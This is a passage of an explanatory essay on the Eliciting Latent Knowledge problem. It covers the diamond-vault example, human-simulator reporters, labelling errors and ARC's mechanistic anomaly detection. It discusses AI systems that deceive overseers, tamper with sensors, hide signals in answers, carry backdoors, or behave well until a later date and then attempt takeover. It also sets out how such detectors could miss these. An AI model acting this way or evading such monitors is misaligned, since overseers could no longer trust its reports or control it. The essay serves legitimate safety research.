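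Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study a "student" model that learns from less accurate supervisors. For a broad class of linear learners, they prove that the student filters out errors it cannot represent and inherits those it can. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two different worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one world and 6 in the other. The worlds differ only in whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest errors. A reporter is not a linear learner, but the result is a bad sign for ELK. A predictor that forecasts what people do already represents much about them, so a reporter built on top of it is well placed to inherit their habits.

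People's errors tend to be regular. According to *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025), people who label complex texts under time pressure make systematic errors because of faulty reasoning or social biases, so the usual remedies for random noise may not work. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), five annotators judged which of two blog posts a man had written. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate.

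Much of the research on contested labels pursues a goal that would be harmful here. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training on the full spread of annotators' answers instead of the majority's, so that a model's uncertainty matches people's disagreement. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning and prioritises the most ambiguous items, which improved results on recognising emotions and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Other methods predict each annotator's labels separately. These are sensible aims if the question is how people will react to a text, but training a reporter this way rewards knowledge of the labellers on exactly the scenes where the simulator has its advantage. According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic dialects, nobody had yet measured the effects of these methods separately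 on contested and unanimous items. Measuring this would help show whether training on disagreement changes answers about clear cases.

### Penalising only unambiguous errors

In an appendix on data errors, Christiano and colleagues accept that any arbitrariness in people's answers gives the simulator an advantage when the model is trained to imitate those answers exactly. They propose a different loss. To score an answer A, the training procedure generates an alternative answer A′ and asks a person to compare the two. A gets a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than A′ and 0 otherwise.

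In the example with a million labels, "gone" is unambiguously worse than "safe" for a clearly safe diamond, and both reporters avoid that mistake. On the 1,000 borderline scenes, neither answer is unambiguously worse, so the translator's 500 disagreements add nothing to its loss. Both reporters now have zero loss, however many labels there are.

When the translator and the simulator fit the training labels equally well, the inductive bias decides between them, and a default preference for simple or fast reporters may favour the simulator. Christiano and colleagues consider this the more fundamental obstacle, so they treat data errors as secondary. They also argue that a method whose inductive bias favoured the translator under perfect data would tolerate some small rate of errors, and that researchers can't tell whether imperfect data is a serious obstacle until they know how high that rate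 can be.

The forgiving loss also fails to penalize some answers that deserve a penalty. Suppose the reporter said that the diamond had a 10% chance of staying in the room, and it stayed. Unlikely things happen, so this one outcome doesn't show that 10% was unambiguously worse than 90%, and a reporter that always said 10% might never incur a loss. Christiano and colleagues avoid this problem by having the reporter answer questions about one sampled possible world at a time. In a world where the diamond stays, "no" is unambiguously worse than "yes". To estimate a probability, the owner can sample 100 outcomes of a plan and count the answers. If the reporter says "yes" in 90 of them, the diamond has roughly a 90% chance of staying.

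Developers face another problem if they combine this loss with a reward for informative answers. The model could hide signals in the answers that the loss doesn't penalise, up to 1,000 bits in a thousand yes-or-no questions. The Alignment Research Center raised this objection to some contest entries.

### Labels that only seem clear

The forgiving loss also depends on people noticing that a scene is borderline. A labeller who watches the footage of the slow replacement sees an untouched diamond, so she will consider "no" unambiguously worse than "yes", and the loss may penalise the translator for an answer that was at least defensible. An ambiguity she does not notice affects training in the same way as an ordinary labelling mistake.

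Christiano and colleagues suggest training an AI critic to point out how a person's judgement might be wrong. If the critic told the labeller that someone had been replacing the atoms, she could withhold her judgement and the scene would drop out of the data. They think the critic's task is fairly easy for an AI that can predict events, people's judgements and the truth. People can doubt many scenes without harm, as long as enough remain on which they are confident and their error rate is low enough for the method to tolerate, perhaps one in a billion. But Christiano and colleagues concede that a sufficiently sophisticated critic might make people doubt anything, which could remove clear thefts from the data along with borderline scenes. They hope to prevent this with techniques in which AIs check one another, such as debate, but do not work out the details.

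Training the translator on less data would also help. If 10,000 labels were enough, training could tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. The example's rate of borderline scenes, one in 1,000, would still be too high, since about ten of the 10,000 labels would be for borderline scenes and the translator would disagree with about five of those. Some ways of learning from less data may also favour the simulator, especially those that let the reporter share parts of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues expect that the translator may need a lot of data in the hardest cases, where it is complicated compared with the predictor.

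Their last proposal is to concentrate on the labels that matter most. Collecting a billion labels without a mistake requires an error rate of around one in a billion, and checking every label that carefully might cost too much. But if a few labels determine which reporter training produces, developers may be able to find them. They would take some scenes on which the two reporters disagree, estimate how strongly each training label pushes the reporter towards the simulator's answers, and discard or recheck the most influential labels. This works better for a single mistake, like the scarf on the pedestal, than for a habit repeated across many labels. Each of a thousand such labels may have little influence, and rechecking them would produce the same answers, so developers would have to recognise the habit and discard the whole group.

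*Trust Functions* (2026) develops a related idea, learning which of a weak supervisor's labels to trust. It aims to identify the correct labels, but a filter for borderline scenes would have to recognise when neither label is correct.

Developers could also leave the habits in the data and describe the labellers to the model, as *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* does with evaluators. In a small test, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum was right, and training often rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers. Without any description of the evaluator, it agreed with 47.9% of the wrong answers. The researchers told other models how suggestible each evaluator was during training, then told them after training that the evaluator was not suggestible at all. These models agreed with 21.6% of the wrong answers on average, although the habit persisted in three of the nine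 training runs. The same method might work for labelling conventions in borderline scenes if someone could describe them, but people often don't know how they settle such cases.

Training without human labels would give the simulator no human habits to copy, but indeterminate questions cause problems there too. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested such methods, along with methods that train on easy questions in the hope that the training carries over to hard ones. One test mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with political value judgements. A good method would give correct solutions high truth scores, wrong solutions low ones, and value judgements scores in between. No method did this reliably.

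So ambiguity merely adds noise if people label ambiguous cases at random. If they label them predictably and training rewards exact imitation, ambiguity helps produce the reporter that calls a swapped diamond safe, so it can hardly excuse that reporter's answer. The forgiving loss removes this effect where people recognise the ambiguity. Even then, premise 5 of the argument, that training may produce the human simulator, still holds, because training can select the simulator when it and the honest reporter have equal loss.

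## Asking why the scene looks normal

Even if borderline scenes have no effect on training, the owner may still run into one. If someone has been replacing his diamond atom by atom, "Is it the same diamond?" has no definite answer. Christiano and colleagues would have him ask instead why the diamond on the screen looks like the one that was there yesterday. Normally it looks the same because it has sat undisturbed on its pedestal, but in this case it's because somebody chose every new atom to match the old one. He can tell these explanations apart without deciding what makes a diamond the same diamond.

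An explanation of this kind describes the scene's *causal history*, the chain of events that produced the sensor readings. Christiano and colleagues care about it because of cases involving people rather than diamonds. Suppose a powerful AI is in charge and the cameras show people living safe, contented lives. The natural explanation is that the AI met their needs, they carried on as usual, and working sensors recorded it. Other histories would produce the same recordings. The cameras might be pointing at a film, at automata built to look human, or at actors trained to look happy. The original people might still be there, with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

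All these histories break the normal causal structure of the world. A film or a set of automata could look like almost anything, and it looks like people going about their day only because someone worked hard to make it look that way. Christiano and colleagues want a reporter that can tell the expected history from the alternatives, but it doesn't have to describe the alternative in any detail. If the real events involve technology that nobody understands, they would accept "it just happened by chance", since the owner would still learn that the ordinary story is false.

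### A chair, a ship and a strawberry

Suppose an AI represents the world as constantly changing physical fields, and its owner asks at 7:06 whether this is the chair he was sitting on at 7:05. Christiano and colleagues think the answer should still be "yes". In the owner's picture of the world, the chair looks practically identical a minute later because it is the same chair. If someone had removed it at 7:05 and left a look-alike, the explanation "It looks the same because nothing has happened to it" would clearly be false, even if the switch relied on principles the owner could never understand. If someone had instead replaced the whole chair within that minute, one tiny piece at a time, people could argue about whether it was still the same chair, but something would clearly have happened to it.

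If the replacement takes many years, we get the ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle about a ship whose planks people replace until none of the original wood is left. Philosophers still disagree about whether it is the same ship, but it is much easier to explain why it looks the same. When people replace a part, they tend to choose a similar one. That history differs from that of a ship nobody touched, but it is ordinary maintenance. So an owner could have a true account of the causes and still not know whether to object. The diamond's owner might be content if a jeweller had replaced its atoms at his request, and alarmed if a stranger had.

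In the third case, someone asks an AI to make a strawberry on a plate from scratch. Christiano and colleagues do not expect a right answer to "Is that really a strawberry?", because nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms count. But the owner can ask where it came from. If the AI assembled it from raw atoms, the best answer in his terms may be that something beyond his understanding happened, which is very different from "someone picked it from a strawberry plant". The AI might also have built a plant with the correct DNA, which may or may not count as a strawberry plant. So he asks where the plant came from, and keeps going back through seeds and parent plants. An ordinary history leads back to an undisputed strawberry plant that was growing before the AI did anything strange.

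Someone still has to decide which steps along the way are ordinary. Commercial growers raise most strawberry plants from runners, which are shoots from a parent plant, rather than from seed. A reporter that accepted only plants grown from seed would flag most of the strawberries in shops as abnormal.

### Miasma and the capital of France

Causal questions work less well when people's own explanation is badly wrong. Suppose an AI's model of flu involves viruses, while its overseers believe in miasma, the old theory that bad air causes disease. Christiano and colleagues do not require the AI to teach the overseers about germs. They also would not count a wrong answer about miasma as a counterexample to a training method, because the overseers' idea is too vague to determine the right answer.

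If ten guests fall ill after a party and miasma is the overseers' only explanation for such outbreaks, they would like the reporter to say that miasma was present, since something real produces the pattern the overseers call miasma. If a terrorist obtained the guest list and poisoned all ten, the pattern would be the same, but blaming miasma would be wrong. Whether a virus caught from a handshake counts as miasma remains ambiguous. Fortunately, the overseers also understand the question "Did someone poison them?", which has a clear answer whatever they believe about the air.

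In the last case, Alice asks Bob for the capital of France and he says "Paris". She assumes that he knows the answer and is giving it honestly. Her assumption corresponds to the process in his brain that recalls facts, although she has no idea how it works. Now suppose that someone has replaced that part of his brain with a tiny machine that computes the answer and makes his neurons produce the word. Philosophers could argue about whether Bob answered her at all, but the explanation that he said it because he learned it in school is clearly false.

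Suppose Alice asked Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he said "7" because tiny machines had disturbed the electrical field in one neuron. Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as an explanation, because Alice never had a more detailed one that the machines would make false. Causal questions can expose interference only when it contradicts an explanation people already have, so they can miss manipulation that produces no visible sign.

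### When the normal reason is itself in doubt

An altered scene can look normal even if nobody worked to make it so. When a caterer swaps one folding chair for another from the same stack, the room looks the same, but neither the caterer nor the factory that made the chairs alike was trying to fool anybody. An AI's search for plans can also make an altered scene look normal without any intention to deceive. If one careless theft in a million happens to leave good footage, a search through many millions of plans for ones that produce good footage may well find such a theft.

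The causal question still works in both examples because it does not depend on there being a culprit. "Nothing has happened to the chair" is also false after the caterer's swap. How suspicious the owner should be depends on how much the sensors record. If footage can distinguish his diamond from all but one in a million substitutes, a substitute that passes has almost certainly gone through some kind of selection. A blurred image that any lump of glass would match gives him much less information.

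"The normal reason" can have borderline cases too. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes the normal reason for a steady image as light reflecting from a stable arrangement of atoms into the camera. But many cameras process what they record. Here are three imaginary ones, each of which shows a diamond if the diamond is in place:

| Camera | Image if a thief leaves the pedestal empty | Image if a thief leaves a glass pebble |
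|---|---|---|
| Averages several frames to remove grain | Empty pedestal | Pebble |
| Fills in the detail of small bright objects from stored pictures of the diamond | Empty pedestal | Diamond |
| Plays a recording | Diamond | Diamond |

The averaging camera shows the diamond for the normal reason, and the recording clearly does not. With the camera that fills in detail, light from the diamond makes a bright object appear in the image, but the object's facets come from stored pictures. Competent speakers could disagree about whether this image looks right for the normal reason, even when the real diamond is on the pedestal. The owner can again ask a clearer question instead, such as what the camera would show if someone left a pebble there.

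An abnormal history also does not always mean there was a theft, because someone could play the recording while the diamond is still safely in place. The owner would have good reason to reject that plan even though the diamond was never taken.

It also matters how detailed the explanation of the normal case is. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a replica that matches it down to the position of every atom. Light reflects from the same arrangement of atoms before and after, so the explanation about light seems to hold. ARC's answer is to also ask why the arrangement is stable, since an explanation based only on light would miss the difference. Normally, the forces between the atoms hold them in place against small disturbances. In the swap, the arrangement stayed the same through an enormous disturbance because of careful engineering.

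So asking about causes moves some of the ambiguity elsewhere and removes much of the rest. In the batch above, 5 scenes were clear swaps and 100 were borderline, so the human simulator could outscore the translator. If 80 of the borderline scenes are hidden piecemeal replacements and the owner asks whether anyone has replaced any part of the diamond, the simulator's "no" is clearly wrong about 85 scenes, and 20 remain borderline. By the earlier formula, the simulator makes at least 85 − 20 = 65 more errors than the translator under every acceptable reading.

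### Looking for the normal reason inside the predictor

Even with a better question, training can still produce a human simulator, which would answer "nothing has happened to it" whenever the footage looked right. In November 2022 Christiano described ARC's plan to use *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which does not need the model to answer in words. It tries to flag a prediction that a model has reached in an unusual way, without defining that way or what "diamond" means.

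Mark Xu, who wrote the original ELK report with Christiano and Cotra, explained mechanistic anomaly detection in an interview with Filan (2023). A factory can discard faulty products without knowing what faults to expect, by measuring each product and rejecting any that are far from the average. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies this method to the reasoning that leads to an output instead of the output itself. Suppose a model has learned to add and then receives larger numbers than it has ever seen. If it adds them with the same algorithm, the detector should not flag an anomaly, because the mechanism has not changed.

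In the vault example, developers first collect scenes in which the diamond looks safe because it is safe. They then find an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights and the kind of inputs it receives, of why it keeps predicting such a specific pattern, with millions of pixels that are consistent across cameras and steady over time. When the diamond also looks safe in the footage predicted for a new plan, they test whether the same explanation accounts for it.

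ARC proposes a test in the Game of Life, where the difference between mechanisms is exact. One sensor reads the cell at position (25, 25) and another reads the cell at (75, 75). In every training example where the second sensor finds a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled from one to the other. In a new example, two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same timing. The readings match those in training, and the detector has to detect that their cause is different. The example involves no borderline concept, so it is a fair test of the method, but it doesn't test how the method handles filled-in images.

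Real explanations have many parts, and "clean" data may contain a little tampering that nobody noticed. ARC's proposed algorithm allows for this. In the simplest version, the diamond looks safe for N separate reasons, which account for shares p₁, p₂, …, p_N of the training scenes that look safe. Developers pick a number ε larger than the share they think could be due to tampering. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if its shares add up to at least 1 − ε. The score of a new scene is

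score(x) = the smallest fraction of the prediction for x that any plausibly good set explains

A low score means that the prediction may rest entirely on reasons that developers can't rule out as bad.

Suppose nobody touches the diamond in 97% of the training scenes, a guard stops a thief in 2.95%, and undetected tampering explains the remaining 0.05%. Let ε be 0.1%. A plausibly good set can leave out the tampering scenes, so a new scene of tampering scores 0 and sets off the alarm. The guard's successes are too common to leave out, so a new one scores 1 and passes. But if the guard had succeeded in only 0.04% of the training scenes, a plausibly good set could leave those out too, and his next success would also score 0 and set off the alarm.

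ARC considers such false alarms manageable when new scenes resemble the training data. Developers can make ε smaller by collecting cleaner data, or have the AI produce plans that succeed for the usual mix of reasons. The algorithm must also restrict what counts as a reason. If any hand-picked set of scenes qualified, some plausibly good set would always omit the new scene, and the detector would flag everything.

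### Good surprises and familiar betrayals

False alarms get worse when the AI faces something new. If no training scene contains a robbery, a clever new defence is as unusual as tampering, and the detector may treat them alike. ARC suggests using a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether nobody attempts a theft or the AI stops one, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is there. When a thief tampers with both sensors, the readings still look normal, but the diamond isn't what causes them.

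The detector would therefore also test why the two sensors agree. It would look for an explanation that covers their agreement in training and each of their readings in the new scene, but as little else as possible. With the new defence, any such explanation has to involve the diamond, so it also explains why the sensors agree. With the doctored sensors, tampering can account for each reading without explaining the agreement, which triggers the alarm. "The diamond is safe" then means, roughly, whatever normally makes the sensors agree. ARC put this idea aside until it knew more about what its explanations would look like.

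A later proposal relies on half-finished tampering looking incoherent. If you delete half of an honest AI's actions, the diamond may be gone, but every camera will show that. If you delete half of a tampering plan, one camera may show a diamond and another an empty pedestal. David Matolcsi, the former ARC theorist who wrote *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, finds this clever but sees several gaps. A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion subsets to check, although an efficient search could probably get around that. An AI that hires people to doctor the cameras might leave no half-finished version to find. And if a robber is trying to doctor the cameras, an honest AI that defends them all would look like it was tampering, because deleting half of its actions would leave half of the cameras unprotected.

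Matolcsi also expects many more false alarms than his former colleagues do. He suspects that a robber with a slightly unfamiliar drill might cause one, whereas they expected false alarms only from outlandish events. He doubts that the disagreement is even well defined, because nobody has a working algorithm whose behaviour they could disagree about.

A detector could also miss a betrayal because the AI's reasoning is familiar from training. Filan gave Xu the example of an AI that checks the date every day, behaves well until day 50 and then tries to take over. He asked whether its reasoning on day 50 would be anything new if training ended on day 40. Xu replied that any explanation of the AI's good behaviour in training must include the fact that the date check always gave the same result. That part of the explanation fails on day 50, so the detector should flag the change without knowing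 what the AI intends.

The same rule would flag an AI that sees the date 2024 for the first time. Xu thinks this is tolerable as long as new cases come from the same source as the training data. With a million training examples, roughly one new case in a million should contain something the detector has not seen, and developers can lower the rate by collecting more examples. For cases from a different source, he accepted Filan's worry as "an extremely valid objection". Someone learning chess for the first time is reasoning as before only under a very general description of their reasoning, and that description also fits an AI that has always been waiting for its chance to take over and now acts on it.

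As with the ship of Theseus, it can be unclear what counts as "the same reasoning". Some cases are still clear. A doctored feed, for example, shows a diamond for a different reason than normal footage does. But a detector needs a threshold, so it must also classify the cases where people would hesitate.

### Two mechanisms that look alike from inside

The plan also assumes that a different mechanism leaves a difference that someone can find with a reasonable amount of computation. The Alignment Research Center's best illustration of how this might fail comes from number theory. Fermat's test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a smaller number a and seeing whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes, and composite numbers usually fail. But 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 passes for every a. It is a Carmichael number, one of the rare composites that pass because of a set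 of coincidences. In this case, 561 − 1 = 560 happens to be divisible by 3 − 1, 11 − 1 and 17 − 1.

Passing Fermat's test corresponds to good footage, a prime to a safe diamond, and a Carmichael number to tampering. Suppose an AI contains only Fermat's test and searches for numbers that pass it and have some property that is rare among primes. It might return Carmichael numbers repeatedly, and nothing in its calculation would show that anything was wrong. A reporter could not learn to translate a distinction that the predictor doesn't make and that no efficient calculation could add. The owner would lose the diamond even if we called this ignorance instead of dishonesty.

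Fast tests do catch Carmichael numbers, so the example shows only what a failure might look like. ARC knew of no case in which two clearly distinct mechanisms produce the same result and no efficient method can separate them. But people had Fermat's test for a long time before they found a fast and reliable test in the 1970s, and it is not obvious how a machine could get from one to the other automatically. Christiano gave about a 20% chance that distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable in a sense strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If they are not, he would rely on properties of tampering other than its strangeness. For example, developers could build sensors so robust that nobody fools them by accident, and then try to detect deliberate attempts to fool them.

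### Where the research stands

In 2022, ARC spent about a third of its research effort on using explanations to detect anomalies. A 2026 overview on ARC's blog, written as one researcher's view, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan. If it worked, it would deal with both deceptive AIs and AIs that cheat to earn reward. But nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the work is "mostly on the back burner".

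ARC now works mainly on predicting a network's average behaviour from its weights, at least as accurately as one could by running it on sample inputs. It hopes to apply such estimates to rare, catastrophic behaviour. With the company AIcrowd, ARC has launched a contest to improve its methods for networks with random weights, which are far simpler than trained ones. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimated that one to ten full-time staff work on this agenda.

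Other researchers have built detectors without a theory of explanation. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others. Their detectors looked for unusual internal activity, but none worked for every model and task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that progress depends on better ways of dividing a network into mechanisms. Current tools can identify which features of an input are active in a network, but not which of the network's mechanisms are in use. A detector might not need a full description of each mechanism, as long as it can flag an unfamiliar one.

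In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a model's weights, without dividing the network into parts, and record how the loss on each input changes. If the loss on a new input moves with the losses on trusted examples, the model is probably handling them similarly. If it moves independently, the trusted examples can't account for the output, and the method flags it. They reason that a hidden mechanism must not disturb normal behaviour, so it tends to be sensitive to weight changes that barely affect normal behaviour.

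The method beat earlier detectors at finding planted backdoors, secret triggers that make a model misbehave. It requires examples in which developers trust the model's mechanism as well as its answer. For the vault, these would be scenes in which the owner already knows that the footage looks normal because the diamond is there. ARC described finding backdoors as a clean test, but a much more artificial one than telling a real diamond from a doctored camera feed.

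In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still expects explanations of a model's predictions to help developers define its goals by the causes of good-looking observations. ARC has spent little time on the details recently because he thinks finding explanations at all will probably be the bottleneck. In the discussion below the post, he describes a partial substitute, which is to estimate the chance that an investigation would turn up something horribly wrong. That estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take over, unless no investigation would reveal the takeover. To handle that case, he says, researchers will eventually have to work out how to refer to the causes of what people observe.

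## Whether the model can be said to know the answer

A critic can accept that the diamond is plainly gone and still defend the human simulator, because training can only elicit knowledge that a model has, and "know" is a vague word too. Suppose a predictor forecasts doctored footage correctly without anything we would call knowledge of the theft. The reporter's answer that the diamond is safe is then false, but it conceals nothing the predictor knows. In the simplest case, the robber fools the predictor as well as the owner, and even the direct translator will answer that the diamond is safe. The argument therefore needs a separate defence of premise 4, that the predictor represents the difference between a safe diamond and a stolen one.

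### What would show that a model knew better

Christiano and colleagues don't expect a definition of knowledge until somebody solves the whole problem. They list features that together strongly suggest a model knew a better answer than the one it gave. They don't claim that knowledge requires all of these features, and they can imagine a model that has them all and still doesn't really know. The list can be applied to a case where a robber quickly swaps the diamond for a fake, the predictor forecasts footage of a diamond, and the reporter answers "yes" when the owner asks whether his diamond is still on the pedestal.

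Some of the features concern the question. It must be about something in the world, such as the diamond's location, and have a plain meaning both in this case and in the relevant training examples. The two answers must be very different, as "yes" and "no" are. The diamond's location must also have visible effects that people roughly understand. The owner knows that a diamond on the pedestal makes one appear on his screen, but he need not know what else could make one appear there.

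The model must also understand the question, in the sense already described, and know how people think a diamond's location affects the footage. When people can work out the location themselves, the model should be able to answer correctly if doing so would lower its loss.

The remaining features concern the computation. The diamond's location must matter to the model's task, and it does, because a forecast that is good when the diamond is on the pedestal is bad when the diamond is gone. Something in the computation must reliably track the location, and this tracking must help explain the model's low loss. The tracking must also occur on this particular plan. The forecast should have a much lower loss in the real world, where the diamond is gone, than in some alternative world where "yes" is the better answer.

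The swap meets this last condition, but not against every alternative. If the fake is perfect and nobody sees the robber, the footage is the same as if the diamond had stayed, so the forecast does equally well in both worlds. An imperfect swap avoids this problem, since the fake might catch the light differently in a few pixels. Even if the swap is perfect, we can compare it with a different world, such as one where the robber drops his tools and fails to reach the diamond. The forecast of undisturbed footage would do badly there. Christiano and colleagues ask only for "some kind of counterfactual", which leaves the choice open.

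### The argument from prediction

Behind these conditions is the idea that a predictor could not foresee the fake's image without somehow representing the swap. The image depends on two things a plan can do:

| What the plan does | Footage afterwards |
|---|---|
| Leaves the diamond alone | One stone |
| Removes the diamond and leaves a fake | One stone |
| Removes the diamond and leaves nothing | Empty pedestal |
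| Adds a fake beside the diamond | Two stones |

A predictor that gets all four right must respond to the removal and to the fake. But the top two rows have the same footage, so a predictor could in principle record only that one stone is visible, and not which stone it is.

Forgetting which stone is on the pedestal can cause wrong predictions later. Suppose both plans continue with someone heating the stone in oxygen until it is hot enough to burn a diamond. A real diamond burns away, while a glass fake melts. A predictor that reads the plan one action at a time, and has forgotten which stone is there, will make the same forecast for both plans and get at least one wrong.

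Let s(h) be the predictor's internal state after a history h, and suppose its forecast for a continuation c depends only on s(h) and c. If c leads to different footage after h than after h′, a predictor that forecasts both correctly must have s(h) ≠ s(h′), because equal states would produce equal forecasts.

The argument doesn't cover differences that never affect any footage the predictor has to forecast. An AI containing only Fermat's test, as in the number theory example, can forecast perfectly which numbers will pass the test without distinguishing primes from Carmichael numbers. The argument also shows only that the state contains the information. The written list of the plan's actions contains it too, and nobody thinks the list knows about the theft, even though anyone able to work through it would discover the theft.

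Philosophers make the same distinction about language models. According to *Are language models rational?* (2024), a system that merely carries information does not thereby have beliefs, and even in minds that have beliefs, many representations are not beliefs. *two challenges for elk* presents the difficulty of telling beliefs from other representations as a challenge to ARC's project. In the vault, for example, a predictor good enough to forecast what the owner will do next may represent both "the diamond is in the robber's bag" and "the owner thinks the diamond is on the pedestal", and a reporter has to use the right one. The conditions about computation help, because the forecast of what happens to the diamond in the fire depends on the first representation, not the second.

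### A predictor that is only a table

A giant table could make perfect forecasts without calculating anything. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses an example from the philosopher Ned Block, a model that stores a response for every situation. Some of the responses might look like lies, but studying how the model stores some of these would not help anyone find the others.

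The vault version is a table that pairs each opening video and plan with the footage that follows. It trivially passes the argument from prediction, because it forecasts the fake's image and its state after each history is a different row number. But the critic is right about this predictor, because the rows in which the diamond is gone need not have anything else in common. A direct translator would need a second table listing where the diamond is in every row, and whoever wrote that table would be supplying the knowledge. If the reporter said the diamond was still there after a swap, it would be wrong, but it would be hard to claim that the model knew better.

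A lookup table with a row for every possible plan would be far too large to build. With ten possible actions at each of 80 steps, it would need 10⁸⁰ rows, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. The SmartVault's predictor is useful only because it can forecast the results of plans that nobody has tried. To do that with a feasible amount of memory, it has to reuse calculations across plans, and a calculation that it reuses whenever a diamond moves is a good candidate for one that tracks the diamond.

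Less extreme systems are harder to dismiss. Smith and colleagues mention a chess program that searches through possible moves and often makes discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to let another attack. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program may have no component that represents them, since each one may come out of the search independently. Similarly, a predictor might correctly forecast thousands of thefts with no component that represents theft.

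### When the diamond is scattered through the model

A predictor might also contain the diamond's location only as a very complicated function of its internal state. A reporter would then need an equally complicated translation from that state to answers, and a complicated enough translation can supply the answers itself. Suppose the state consists of 1,000 numbers, and the reporter multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. For almost any 1,000 scenes and any pattern of answers, even a random one, some choice of weights will reproduce the pattern, so a perfect score on those scenes would not be evidence that the predictor knows where the diamond is.

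We can estimate how much evidence a dictionary of a given size needs. Suppose people have correct answers for 100,000 scenes, with no pattern in them beyond what happened in each vault, so that writing them down takes 100,000 bits. If a reporter gets every answer right and we can write its dictionary in 20,000 bits, it must have taken at least 80,000 bits from the predictor's states. If its dictionary takes 500,000 bits, it may have memorised all the answers. The more scattered the predictor's representation of the diamond is, the longer the dictionary must be, and the more answers people need before a good score shows that the reporter didn't just memorise them. Even the reporter with the shorter dictionary might be a human simulator, which gets its information from the part of the state that describes the footage.

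ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes a way to give the reporter less freedom. In its example, the model simulates a grid of cells and has no component for a glider, a pattern of five cells that travels across the grid. The model outputs only the readings of two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal and each fire on 0.1% of time steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps. This happens on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often, so the scientists watching the readings suppose that some object travels between the sensors.

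They then look for an explanation of the excess inside the model. The five cells of a glider sometimes appear by chance, and sometimes nothing gets in their way. A crude calculation based on these two events predicts the pattern on about 0.004% of steps, which is too low but 40 times the rate for independent sensors. To find out whether a glider caused a new pair of readings, they check whether both events happened in the simulation. "Glider" now has to mean whatever produces the excess, so a reporter can't give the word an arbitrary meaning. ARC's proposal for the vault uses the same idea. It defines the diamond's safety as whatever normally makes the sensors agree, though ARC was not sure this would work.

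### Many dictionaries for the same answers

A logician might doubt that there is a single correct dictionary to find. In model theory, a branch of logic, an interpretation assigns every word to something in a domain of objects, which makes each sentence true or false. If we treat the predictor's internals as the domain and people's training answers as the sentences, training the reporter amounts to searching for an interpretation that makes the answers true, and there may be many such interpretations.

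Suppose the vault also contains an egg in a bowl, and that in every training scene the diamond and the egg are either both in place or both gone. One dictionary matches "diamond" and "pedestal" with the predictor's representations of the diamond and the pedestal. A second matches them with its representations of the egg and the bowl. Under both dictionaries, "The diamond is on the pedestal" is true in exactly the same training scenes. When a robber takes only the diamond, the egg is still in its bowl, so the second dictionary gives the answer "yes", which is true under that dictionary.

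A single training scene in which the egg moves alone would rule out the scrambled dictionary, but a reporter might also construct a new dictionary for each scene. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in standard formal logic is true under some interpretation. If the predictor has enough internal parts, a reporter could predict what a person would answer and then look for a dictionary that makes the answer true. It would be a human simulator, but it could be described as translating the predictor. If no dictionary is more correct than the others, the critic can say that the model "knew" about the theft only under one interpretation among many.

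Christiano and colleagues reply that other questions can narrow down the interpretations. They imagine two worlds with identical training answers. In one, "Is there a diamond in the room?" is about the room, while in the other it means "Do I believe there is a diamond in the room?" The worlds differ only in their science fiction, where the two questions sometimes have different answers. Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to answer differently in the two worlds, and they accept that something besides the training answers must cause this. People who can't stage a successful theft can still describe one and explain what else would be true if it happened, so developers can check whether the reporter's answers are consistent. If there are enough questions and they are precise enough, the simplest way to answer them all may be the intended one.

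In the vault, the owner could also ask what a scale under the pedestal would show, what is in the robber's bag, and whether the stone would burn. If each question eliminated half of the remaining dictionaries, 20 questions would reduce a million of them to about one. But these questions would not eliminate the human simulator, because a deceived person's beliefs are consistent with each other, including that the scale is normal and the bag is empty.

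The reply therefore doesn't solve the training problem, but premise 4 requires only that one dictionary describe what the predictor represents clearly better than the others do, whether or not training finds it. A dictionary that matches "diamond" with an egg is clearly worse than one that gives sensible answers about the scale, the bag and the fire, and matches "diamond" with what the forecasts depend on.

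One can still object that a predictor may know only how people talk. Given a story in which someone has hacked the camera and the diamond is in a robber's pocket, it may predict that people will say the diamond is not in the vault simply because they accept the story. If one part of the model predicts conversations and an unconnected part predicts footage, it is unclear whether the model understands the question about the vault. The doubt is weaker if the parts work together. For example, to correctly predict that a guard will pick up the stone, notice that it is glass and shout that the diamond is gone, the model has to use its representation of the stone.

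### Standards for belief in language models

The same question arises in practice for language models, because testing a lie detector requires examples in which a model clearly believes something other than what it says. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards, each a matter of degree, for counting an internal representation as a belief. It should be accurate on facts the model can be expected to have learned, coherent across rephrased, negated and combined sentences, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output.

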